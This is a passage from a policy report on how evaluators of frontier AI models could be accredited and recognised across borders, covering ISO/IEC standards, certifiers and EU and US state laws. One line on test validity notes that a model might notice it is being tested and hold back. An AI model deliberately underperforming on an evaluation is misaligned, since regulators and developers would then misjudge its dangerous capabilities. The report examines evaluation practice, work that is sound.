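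Repeating tasks is no substitute for adding more. Suppose the team runs 20 tasks five times each, and the model always solves 12 of them and always fails the other eight. The 100 attempts then show no more than the first 20 did, and the interval is still about 39% to 81%. Another model might also score 60% by solving every task on about three attempts in five. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the second model, which has a 99% chance of solving any one task at least once in five attempts. This is one reason to report reliability separately, as the Princeton researchers want.

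None of these intervals includes uncertainty about the harness. Another team with better prompts and a larger computing budget might get 75 out of 100 from the same model on the same tasks. That score lies outside the first team's interval, though neither team has made an arithmetic mistake. More tasks would narrow both intervals without bringing them together. The intervals are also calculated as if the tasks were a random sample from a well-defined population, but in practice people choose tasks they can build and score.

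An assessor would therefore have to decide how much of this uncertainty the team must put in its reports. The network's document includes an instruction to report standard errors or intervals in its list of common problems, but it does not specify whether the reported figure should allow for a different harness.

Uncertainty becomes a cross-border problem when a law sets a threshold. Suppose country B bars models that would solve 65% or more of such tasks. A regulator that looks only at the score would pass a model that scored 60%. A more cautious regulator might require the whole interval to lie below 65%, which with 100 tasks means a score of 55% or lower, and so would fail the same model on the same report.

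ISO/IEC 17025 calls this choice a decision rule and requires the laboratory to define it clearly. The laboratory must agree on the rule with its customer, here the developer, unless the specification already contains one. B should therefore write the rule into its own law, or accept only the score from the evaluator and make the comparison itself.

### Applying a method well and supporting a claim

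Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between applying a method properly and using one that supports the conclusion. The cyber team could satisfy every clause discussed so far and still use a method that doesn't support its conclusion. An assessor who watches the team at work learns how well it applies the method, but needs other evidence to judge whether the score supports a claim about danger.

ISO/IEC 17025 defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and validation as verification where those requirements are adequate for an intended use. It gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that may also be validated for human serum. A laboratory that measures nitrogen in water accurately would still need evidence that the procedure works in serum.

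The hidden-text tasks are valid only for the narrow claim that this model, with these tools and this budget, solves a certain share of similar tasks. Using them to claim that the model could break into a hospital's computer systems is more like using a test validated for water on blood. Real systems may have many machines, people defending them and no hidden text to confirm success. The network observes that automatic scoring tends to favour whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what evaluators care about. A low score also does not show that the model is harmless if the team prompted it badly, or if the model noticed the test and held back.

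NIST's AI standards centre wrote in a post on measurement science that many evaluations do not precisely state what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". The Frontier Model Forum contrasts general-purpose models with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier takes one kind of input and gives a few kinds of answer, so the requirements for testing it are fairly easy to specify. A general-purpose model can take in and produce almost anything, and its developers may not know beforehand which capabilities to test.

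Evidence to close the gap has to come from outside the test. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science reviews of how much empirical support a technique has and where it fails, and US nuclear licensing guidance that compares computer models' predictions with experimental data on reactors. For the cyber team, the equivalent would be a study showing that models with higher scores also do better in realistic attacks on defended networks. The team could then report how well its test predicts performance in those attacks.

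Kalkar and colleagues propose that research or measurement institutes run such studies and share the materials. Each evaluator would justify its choice of method with evidence, and the designating body would judge whether the justification is sufficient. Under the proposal, evaluators would also disclose when no validated method exists for a question. An evaluator that followed this rule today would have to make that disclosure often, which its customers might dislike.

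ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to tell its customer when the method the customer has requested is inappropriate or out of date. If every new model solves nearly all 100 tasks in a test, the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, and the evaluation team ought to tell the developer so before accepting the work. But this duty relies on the team's judgement and is owed to the developer. A regulator in country B who reads the finished report will see the warning only if the report repeats it.

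According to NIST's outline, people cannot evaluate some characteristics as rigorously as high-assurance work requires. In practice, an accredited claim should cover only what the test measured, and regulators should decide what else they need to know.

### A scope for one narrow test

An applicant normally begins by listing the tests and methods it wants in its scope, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* from IAS, another accreditation body. The cyber team's list could start with this invented entry.

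| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Item tested | General-purpose language model, identified by developer, version and the service that runs it |
| Property measured | Share of tasks in which the model, without human help, exploits a flaw in one isolated computer and retrieves a hidden text |
| Method | In-house procedure, version 1.0: 100 tasks not used for tuning, three attempts each, average over all attempts, fixed computing budget |
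| Equipment | Named harness and version; isolated test machines without internet access |
| Access needed | Model with its cyber safeguards switched off; full transcripts |
| Scoring | Program checks for the hidden text; staff read transcripts of solved tasks for cheating, and a sample of failed ones |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the choice of tasks; effect of the harness described separately |
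| Language | English |
| Not covered | Defended systems or networks of several machines; strength of safeguards; help to human attackers; opinions on release |

An assessor could check almost every line of this entry, but its long list of exclusions contains most of what a government wants to know. A broader entry, such as "evaluation of cyber capability", would look more useful in a law but give the assessor much less to check.

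The access line would exclude any report on a model the team could reach only in its public version. Because the method is the team's own, cross-border recognition of this entry would work properly only if a foreign team used the same procedure and tasks, or if someone had shown that the two teams' procedures give comparable scores. The tasks will eventually become too easy, so the entry needs an expiry date that reflects how quickly new models appear.

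### Who already holds accreditation

The nearest existing example is the Łukasiewicz Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity, a state research institute in Katowice, Poland. Its testing laboratories hold accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 under number AB 261, according to the Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat Akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025). The certificate does not show that the accreditation covers AI testing, because it lists no tests and refers to a separate scope document for them. The accreditation may cover quite different products.

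That one example does not show whether any laboratory elsewhere has an AI test on its scope of accreditation, because each of the many accreditation bodies approves its own laboratories. A laboratory that tests an image classifier against a fixed set of pictures could plausibly qualify today, since both the item and the method are easy to specify. Kalkar and colleagues claim that no accreditation criteria exist for AI evaluators, so it is unlikely that any laboratory has a frontier model test on its scope.

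Accreditation bodies have started to pay attention to AI, partly because the organisations they accredit use it. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces guidance for laboratories and certifiers that use AI, and adds no new requirements. *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from Australia's accreditation body NATA, presents accreditation as a way to verify the competence of organisations that assess AI systems. NATA argues that its assessments suit the task because it draws its reviewers from people who know the systems and their risks. Few people have that knowledge of frontier models, and those who do are seldom independent.

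Cybersecurity laboratories may be the likeliest first applicants. Many already work under ISO/IEC 17025, and they have faced a milder form of the same difficulty, since their tests involve qualitative judgement, changing systems and little guidance written for them. They know how to keep the records assessors want. Most would still have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, which specialist AI evaluators do routinely.

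## Standards for bodies that certify AI management systems and products

Accreditation has moved faster for firms that certify how companies manage AI than for firms that test models. Certifiers of AI management systems have their own international standard, and accreditation bodies have begun to approve firms against it. A government that wants to recognise frontier evaluators might hope to use this system instead of building another.

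### Standards for developers and certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records it uses to control its AI work. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft European adoption. A hospital that buys a chatbot can therefore seek the same certificate as the company that built the underlying model.

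ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that audit and certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers when it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025. BSI also sells such audits, so it benefits if buyers take the warning seriously.

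ISO/IEC 17065 is the general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. A product certifier also needs a scheme, which sets out what the certifier examines, which methods it uses, and how it follows up. ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance on designing such schemes for AI systems.

| Standard | For whom | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide or use AI | Published 2023 |
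| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of any management system | 2015 edition |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | 2012 edition |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designers of certification schemes for AI systems | Draft open to comment by national members |

ISO lists 42007 as a Draft International Standard. The German comment period ran until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), and Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, expects publication in late 2027. As guidance, the document will not by itself give accreditation bodies requirements that a certifier can fail. According to a separate proposal on BSI's standards site, 42007 also does not define how to describe the system under assessment. For a frontier model, that description would need to be as detailed as the "evaluation boundary"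 that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

### An audit of a frontier developer

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form for applicants to NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, sets out 17021-1 and 42006 clause by clause. The clauses show what an audit would involve at the developer of M1, the model in the earlier example. Suppose the developer requires its staff to test every new model for cyber capability and a risk committee to read the results before release.

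The developer first defines the scope of the certificate and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it applies. In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the management system and judge whether the developer is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 they examine whether the system works and whether the developer follows its policies and procedures. They might ask for the committee's minutes on M1, interview the person who ran the tests, and check that the committee saw the results before the release date. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. Shorter audits follow in the next two years, and a renewal audit in the third.

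The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars clients from putting the certifier's mark on laboratory test reports. The standards expressly prohibit a developer from using its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to suggest that M1 is safe.

### Certifiers that hold accreditation

In September 2025 UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS assessors were watching audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India, and UKAS had hired outside specialists and set up a technical committee to define good practice. BSI then became the first certifier to gain the UKAS accreditation, according to a BSI statement carried by ITWeb. It already held accreditation for the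 standard from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA.

BSI presents its two accreditations as a source of extra confidence. If the recognition arrangement worked perfectly, the second accreditation would add little. BSI may have had commercial reasons for wanting both, but its example suggests that buyers and certifiers still care which national body granted the accreditation.

The International Accreditation Forum, whose work on certifiers Global ACI took over, called certificates "equally reliable" when the certifiers conformed to the same standard, and "equivalent" when the certified systems, products or people also conformed to a common standard. The same distinction would help with evaluators, whose scores may not be equivalent even if every evaluator meets ISO/IEC 17025.

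RvA has also accredited certifiers to assess AI products. In March 2026 it accredited DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification company, to assess three kinds of biometric system under the EU AI Act: remote identification, emotion recognition, and the sorting of people into categories by physical or behavioural traits. Days later BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for the same three. An accreditation body can therefore approve an assessor for a narrow class of AI systems before any official assessments begin. These accreditations do not cover general-purpose models, and a certifier must also be designated as an assessor, which the EU calls a notified body, before it can do official work.

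### BSI's three schemes of October 2026

BSI launched three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each examines.

The scheme for high-risk biometric systems follows the AI Act's procedure. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the capabilities of the model and its datasets. BSI has RvA accreditation but still awaits designation. Until it is designated, it runs the scheme as a pilot, which helps providers prepare but does not give them official certification.

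BSI's performance assessment for large language models comes closest to evaluation. It tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or a summarising tool, for correct answers, factual consistency, relevance and toxicity, and the customer receives a report on the application's strengths and weaknesses. The assessment measures whether the product does its job with a company's own data, prompts and filters, but it does not measure dangerous capabilities.

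BSI's risk management assessment examines how well a company controls the risks of one AI product, using a NIST framework and the risk standard ISO/IEC 23894. Successful companies receive a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust, though neither replaces a legally required assessment. Biometric Update mentions no accreditation for this scheme or for the language model tests, so a regulator abroad would have to ask BSI whether they are accredited before relying on either.

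Other certifiers are also adding tests. The German TÜV organisations will start a joint programme in 2027 with three certification levels, according to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. Only the "AI Assurance" level tests properties of the system itself, such as how it handles unexpected inputs.

### Following a procedure and measuring a model

An accredited certifier of management systems has shown that it can tell whether an organisation has a sound system and follows it. The auditors of M1's developer could establish that qualified staff ran the cyber test and that the committee read the score before release. But the records would look the same if the staff had prompted M1 badly and it had solved 20 tasks when it could have solved 60.

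ISO/IEC 42001 also does not specify which tests a developer must run. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026) compared the standard with the AI Act's requirements for quality management. The Act requires design, verification and validation for each AI system, whereas BSI found that the standard has process-level requirements and controls that the organisation can select. Two certified developers could therefore test their models quite differently.

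Certification audits go beyond paperwork. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to judge whether the management system is effective and whether the client has identified the controls its risks call for. A developer that listed cyber misuse as a serious risk but had no test for it should fail on that point. Auditors can also discover things an outside evaluator would miss, such as a committee that approves every release whatever the results, which is a good reason for a government to want both kinds of assessment. But this does not make the certifier competent to check a score, because nothing in the auditor requirements tests whether a person can draw out a model's capabilities.

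Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 comes closer to evaluating an AI system, since the certifier makes a statement about the system itself. But that statement depends on test results, so the question of who can produce them remains. The certifier TÜV SÜD says that few established procedures produce AI test results usable for conformity assessment, which must be statistically valid, fully traceable and obtained by a reproducible method. It was discussing AI in machinery, where the intended function is at least known in advance.

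TÜV SÜD has partnered with QuantPi, a company that tests AI systems. QuantPi says it runs its platform under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, which is not the same as being accredited.

### Rules that evaluators could borrow

Few people have all the expertise an AI audit requires, so ISO/IEC 42006 lets audit teams spread specialist knowledge of the client's technology across their members. Every auditor must still have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent audit experience. An accreditor of frontier evaluators could likewise require everyone on a team to understand language models and the team as a whole to include specialists such as a virologist and an expert in prompting.

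Years of experience are a weak sign of skill in a field this new. The general standard also requires a competent evaluator to observe each new auditor at work, and that requirement would transfer better to AI. An assessor could watch a candidate test a model and ask why they stopped testing when they did.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a team leader normally needs experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because nobody qualifies when the profession is new, audits of information security management count instead for up to two years after the year in which 42006 was published. A scheme for cyber evaluators could likewise accept experience of conventional security testing until a set date.

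Rules on audit time are another promising model. A certifier that spends fewer days on an audit can charge less, and the client may welcome both the shorter audit and the lower price. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore has a compulsory annex for calculating audit time. In the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), the calculation uses the number of people involved in the client's AI work and a list of adjustment factors. The audit team may divide the time among its members but may not reduce the total.

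Evaluators face a similar temptation, because a hurried test tends to make a model look weaker and therefore safer. The invented scope for the cyber team in the previous section specified three attempts at each task and a fixed computing budget. A shared rule could set such minimums for every evaluator. They should be based on whatever affects the score, such as attempts, computing budget and expert hours spent on prompting. Headcount would be the wrong basis, since a small company can release a very capable model, and a minimum number of days would not make up for poor technique.

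The rule on access would transfer almost word for word to AI evaluators. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without that information, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. Under such a rule, an evaluator that needed more access for an adequate evaluation could not simply test through the public chat interface and mention the limitation in a footnote.

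Evaluators would find the independence rules harder to meet. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. Its auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. An organisation that finds a way round a model's safeguards and then helps the developer close it would break these rules, though many people would consider that help the most valuable part of the work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 accepts a two-year gap after consultancy to reduce the conflict of interest. Accreditation bodies could use that figure as a starting point for former employees of developers, for whom the laboratory standard sets no period.

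The AI standard also forbids certifiers from outsourcing audits, although they may contract individual auditors and experts. Evaluators could follow the same rule if they contracted specialists individually, but not if they relied on a subcontractor for all their biology tests.

### The UK's choice between firms and individuals

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered who should hold such credentials. "Assurance" here covers measuring and evaluating the trustworthiness of any AI system. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, and frontier evaluators are a tiny part of that market.

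*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the English and Welsh accountancy body ICAEW, describes three ways to raise quality that the government compared in its roadmap. Accrediting firms through UKAS would give them a mark of credibility based on international standards, but those standards were still few and narrow. Certifying particular processes, such as a performance test, would bring consistency quickly, but it could be expensive for small firms and the criteria might soon be out of date. Certifying or registering individuals would let firms demonstrate their staff's credentials and give people a career path, but someone would first have to design the qualifications. The government thought a regulated professional body might be premature.

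The UK government decided to develop an AI assurance profession in stages. Tech Monitor reports that it rejected process certification in the short term and proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which should eventually lead to a certification scheme for professionals. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, expects AI auditing to be the likely starting point. In its roadmap, the government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, including methods for high-capability systems.

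Certifying individual evaluators would have some advantages in a field as small as frontier evaluation. Evaluators would keep their certificates when they changed employers, and the international arrangement for certifiers already includes the certification of persons. But a qualified evaluator can still work with a poor harness, too small a computing budget or too little access to the model. Only an assessment of the organisation would find those faults, so accrediting firms is a better basis for recognising test reports across borders.

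The government that wrote the roadmap has since left office. GOV.UK still publishes the document, with a note that it first appeared under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The note does not withdraw the policy or commit the new ministers to it. The consortium began work in June 2026 for an initial period of one year, with UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory among its members, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its tasks do not include accrediting firms, and UKAS can continue accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 without waiting for it.

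## Laws and voluntary codes that define a qualified evaluator

Without waiting for accreditation bodies, lawmakers have begun to define who may assess AI models. The European Union has rules for evaluators of general-purpose models and separate rules for bodies that assess high-risk systems. California, Illinois and Connecticut passed laws on AI assessors in 2026, and members of Congress have proposed a federal licence. If these rules had the same requirements, one accreditation could satisfy several of them. Their wording also determines whether a government could accept a foreign evaluator now or would have to change its law first.

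### Evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how to do this, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff.

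Under the code, a signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early and found nobody suitable, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With only a few dozen organisations in the field, a failed search may be a common excuse. A public list of accredited evaluators and their scopes would help a regulator check whether the signatory could have found one.

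To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk it is testing for, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential commercial information it sees. The developer chooses the evaluator without needing advance approval, and the Commission's AI Office may later ask whether the choice was good enough.

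The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026. The office presented a proposal in July to experts from 19 organisations. It wants evaluators to have expertise in the relevant field and in evaluation, and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office had selected them partly for their experience of evaluating general-purpose AI models, so some of them probably expect to be scored on the criteria they commented on.

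An accreditation body decides whether a laboratory meets every requirement for a particular test, so excellent technique cannot make up for a conflict of interest. Under the AI Office's scoring system it might, unless the office sets a minimum for each criterion. The office says it aims to communicate all or part of the system, so evaluators may not be able to work out their own scores beforehand. It also warns that its views may change as the field develops. Other governments could use the scores only if the office published or shared them.

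Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The experts must have expertise in AI, work diligently and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence rule is stricter than the one the AI Office described in October, because it covers the whole industry as well as the company under investigation. An evaluator with a contract from one American developer could test another developer's model under the code, but the Commission might have to reject that evaluator as an appointed expert.

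### The EU's rule on foreign assessors

The AI Act's rule for assessors outside the EU applies to high-risk systems, not to frontier models. Some high-risk systems need assessment by a notified body, which a national authority designates. DEKRA and BSI have been preparing for this work with their Dutch accreditations. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, avoid consultancy work that could compromise its judgement, and have competent staff and suitable cybersecurity. An accreditation certificate helps an applicant prove all this, but the applicant may submit other documents instead.

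Article 39 lets a body from a non-EU country do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets these requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, connects this with the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It says the Commission should actively explore international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so no country can insist on an agreement.

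This route is slower than the one for toys because it requires an agreement between governments. The laboratory in Vietnam can test toys for the American market without a treaty between the two governments because the CPSC relies on the arrangement between accreditation bodies. If a signatory of that arrangement accredited the same laboratory to assess high-risk AI systems, the laboratory still could not act as a notified body until the EU and Vietnam had signed an agreement.

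Frontier models fall under a separate chapter of the Act, which does not use notified bodies, so no evaluator, British or German, can become one for these models. A British evaluator hired by a signatory of the code can start work without an EU agreement, because the code does not restrict where evaluators are based. The EU has a formal procedure for recognising foreign assessors of biometric systems, for example, but none for foreign evaluators of the most capable models.

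### California's designation and its register

California passed two connected laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law a voluntary framework and says it is based on a recommendation from an expert panel convened by the governor.

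The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending them, by 1 January 2028. The statute sets no deadline for designating organisations, though Kalkar and colleagues treat this date as the deadline for designation.

The agency must consider at least four criteria. An IVO should be able to assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods it uses. It should have people with "sufficient technical expertise", manage its conflicts of interest, and be operated and managed independently of the company it assesses. The company may pay it at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the result.

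These four criteria do not cover security, although the agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. An applicant might therefore become an IVO without showing that it can protect an unreleased model, and lose the designation after a leak. The agency can add a security criterion, since the four are only a minimum.

SB 813 also leaves the methods to the applicants, each of which submits the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. Earlier versions gave the state or the assessor a larger role. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill originally had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year periods, to certify models. Developers of certified models would have had a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits. By June 2026 the bill instead created a state commission to write two levels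 of standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. The lower level covered compliance with state law, and IVOs would have assessed whether a system substantially exceeded that level.

The enacted law has no commission or three-year term. California will judge IVOs but set no standards for the models they assess, so two designated IVOs could both report on a model's cyber capabilities after doing quite different tests. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the statute does not require the agency to re-examine the IVO at any fixed interval.

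A clause in the section on designating IVOs could help an evaluator that already holds accreditation. The agency must try to avoid duplicate obligations by accepting reports, assessments and audits "prepared to satisfy substantially similar requirements", if they also meet California's requirements. The clause's placement suggests that an applicant could submit an accreditation body's assessment instead of proving the same points again. The wording does not restrict this to American assessments, but a foreign one would have no automatic effect, because the agency would check its content against its own criteria. California would accept a report about the evaluator without recognising the body that wrote it.

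AB 1405 covers more people but requires less of them at the start. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering from January 2029. To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure that explains the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. It also lists its accreditations, which the state publishes, but accreditation gives an auditor no advantage. The state's website must prominently state that registration is not an endorsement.

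After registration, auditors must follow more demanding conduct rules. An auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. The legislature removed a rule in an earlier version that also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The team as a whole must have the knowledge and skills the audit requires, which resembles the approach of ISO/IEC 42006. The agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

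AB 1405 recognises some assessors on the strength of another authority's approval. Accountants licensed in California count as meeting the rules on independence and competence, provided they follow their own professional standards. So do accountants authorised under Article 5.1 of the state's accountancy law, which lets accountants licensed in other American states practise in California. An accountant licensed in Nevada can therefore rely on that licence, while an AI evaluator, even one with a decade of experience testing language models, has to satisfy each rule directly. Recognition works for accountants because American states have long had similar licences for them, and nothing comparable exists for AI evaluators.

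### Auditors without approval in Illinois

Of these state laws, only Illinois's requires developers to hire an outside auditor. From 2028, frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the enacted act. The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's.

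The audit checks whether the developer follows the act's rules on its safety framework, the published document explaining how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This resembles the management system audit of M1's developer in the previous section. The auditors would examine policies, internal controls and the people responsible for them, and could complete the audit without testing a model.

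The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accountancy firm could meet this requirement by having hired such people before. The Senate's version also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which exist for financial audits but are much less settled for AI.

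Illinois does not name an authority to approve auditors. The developer chooses its own auditor and publishes a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials learn who did the audit when they receive their copy. Morrison Foerster's list of violations subject to civil penalties covers publication, reporting, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework, but does not mention the choice of auditor. The independence rule is clearer. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

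The law is even less specific about the people who test models, and it sets no qualifications for them. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state in its transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved. But it could hire a consultancy with no experience of language models, and the auditor would mostly check whether the developer had followed its framework.

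Under the Illinois act, a developer that complies with a designated federal regime counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the act. A state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as the act and that require independent third-party audits. Morrison Foerster contrasts the audit condition with the equivalent clauses in California's and New York's laws on frontier developers. Illinois could therefore rely on assessors approved by the federal government without examining them itself, but the provision does not extend to assessors approved by the EU, the UK or California.

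### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bills

Connecticut has the arrangement closest to ordinary designation. Under HB 5222, passed in May 2026, the Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A company that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The programme is voluntary and covers AI systems, whereas the Illinois law covers frontier models.

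Connecticut's limit of five assessors makes sense for a pilot, because officials can watch a handful closely, but it would be an awkward basis for recognition by other jurisdictions. An accreditation body approves any laboratory that meets the requirements. If Connecticut turned down an applicant because its five places were full, officials elsewhere could not infer anything about the applicant's competence.

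The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the independent verification organisations (IVOs), and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June, would have the Center license the IVOs instead. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and override some state laws on AI.

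Under either proposal, foreign governments would have one American licence to assess instead of a different arrangement in each state. Either would also fit the Illinois clause on federal regimes if the state agency found the federal requirements strict enough. But the centre already tests models, and under the June draft it would also license the organisations that do similar work. Kalkar and colleagues oppose combining these roles.

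### What evaluators and developers have proposed

Evaluators have also written their own definitions. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and the transparency of its work. An evaluator can put these conditions into a contract with a developer. They are useful to an accreditor because a skilled team with poor access will produce a poor report, but they do not establish whether the team is skilled.

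Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels grade the confidence an audit can give rather than the organisation that does it, but an accreditor could still use them to define the scope of an accreditation. If an organisation were accredited only for AAL-1 work, a foreign regulator would know not to rely on it for anything that requires continuous access. Accreditors in different countries would first have to agree on what an auditor must do at each level.

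Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026, which the California committee's analysis quotes at length. Developers would regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. An independent evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish. The proposal is more specific than the Illinois act about what the evaluator should examine, although Anthropic is itself a developer and has an obvious interest in the rules.

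### The requirements side by side

The table compares texts in force or adopted by governments. California's criteria for IVOs are still to come, so the table shows the statute's requirements instead.

| Text | Expertise | Independence | Security | Review interval | Who decides | Foreign assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expertise in the risk; skill and experience in evaluating models | Independent of the provider | Appropriate information security; protection of confidential information | None for the evaluator | Developer chooses; AI Office may judge the choice | No restriction and no recognition |
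| Experts appointed by the Commission | Expertise in AI | Independent of every AI provider | Duty of confidentiality | Appointed for a particular task | Commission | No recognition of foreign approvals |
| EU notified bodies (high-risk systems only) | Competent staff for the systems assessed | Independent of the provider and its competitors | Suitable cybersecurity; confidentiality | Monitoring by the national authority | National authority | Accepted if the EU has an agreement with the country |
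| California SB 813 | "Sufficient technical expertise" | No operational or management dependence; pay not tied to results | Lapses can lead to suspension | Annual report; no fixed re-examination | Government Operations Agency | No recognition; equivalent assessments may count |
| California AB 1405 | Team has the necessary skills between its members | No interest that impairs judgement; 12-month gap for some former employees | No rule | Updates within 90 days of a material change | No approval; agency can remove auditors | Accreditations listed only; accountants from other US states may qualify |
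| Illinois SB 315 | Demonstrated competence; experience of hiring safety experts | No financial interest on either side; pay not tied to results | Developer may impose protocols | Yearly audit; no review of the auditor | Developer | No recognition; federal regimes can substitute |

Of these texts, only Article 39 has a procedure for recognising an assessor that a foreign authority has approved. None of the texts on frontier models requires the evaluator to be local. A foreign evaluator can enter most of these markets, but it has to prove as much as it would without approval at home.

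### Where one evaluator could satisfy several texts

Suppose a British evaluator holds accreditation for the invented cyber test described earlier, and the developer of M1 wants to use that evaluator in as many places as possible. Any model above the Illinois threshold is also above the EU's, so a large developer that sells M1 in both markets would have duties in both.

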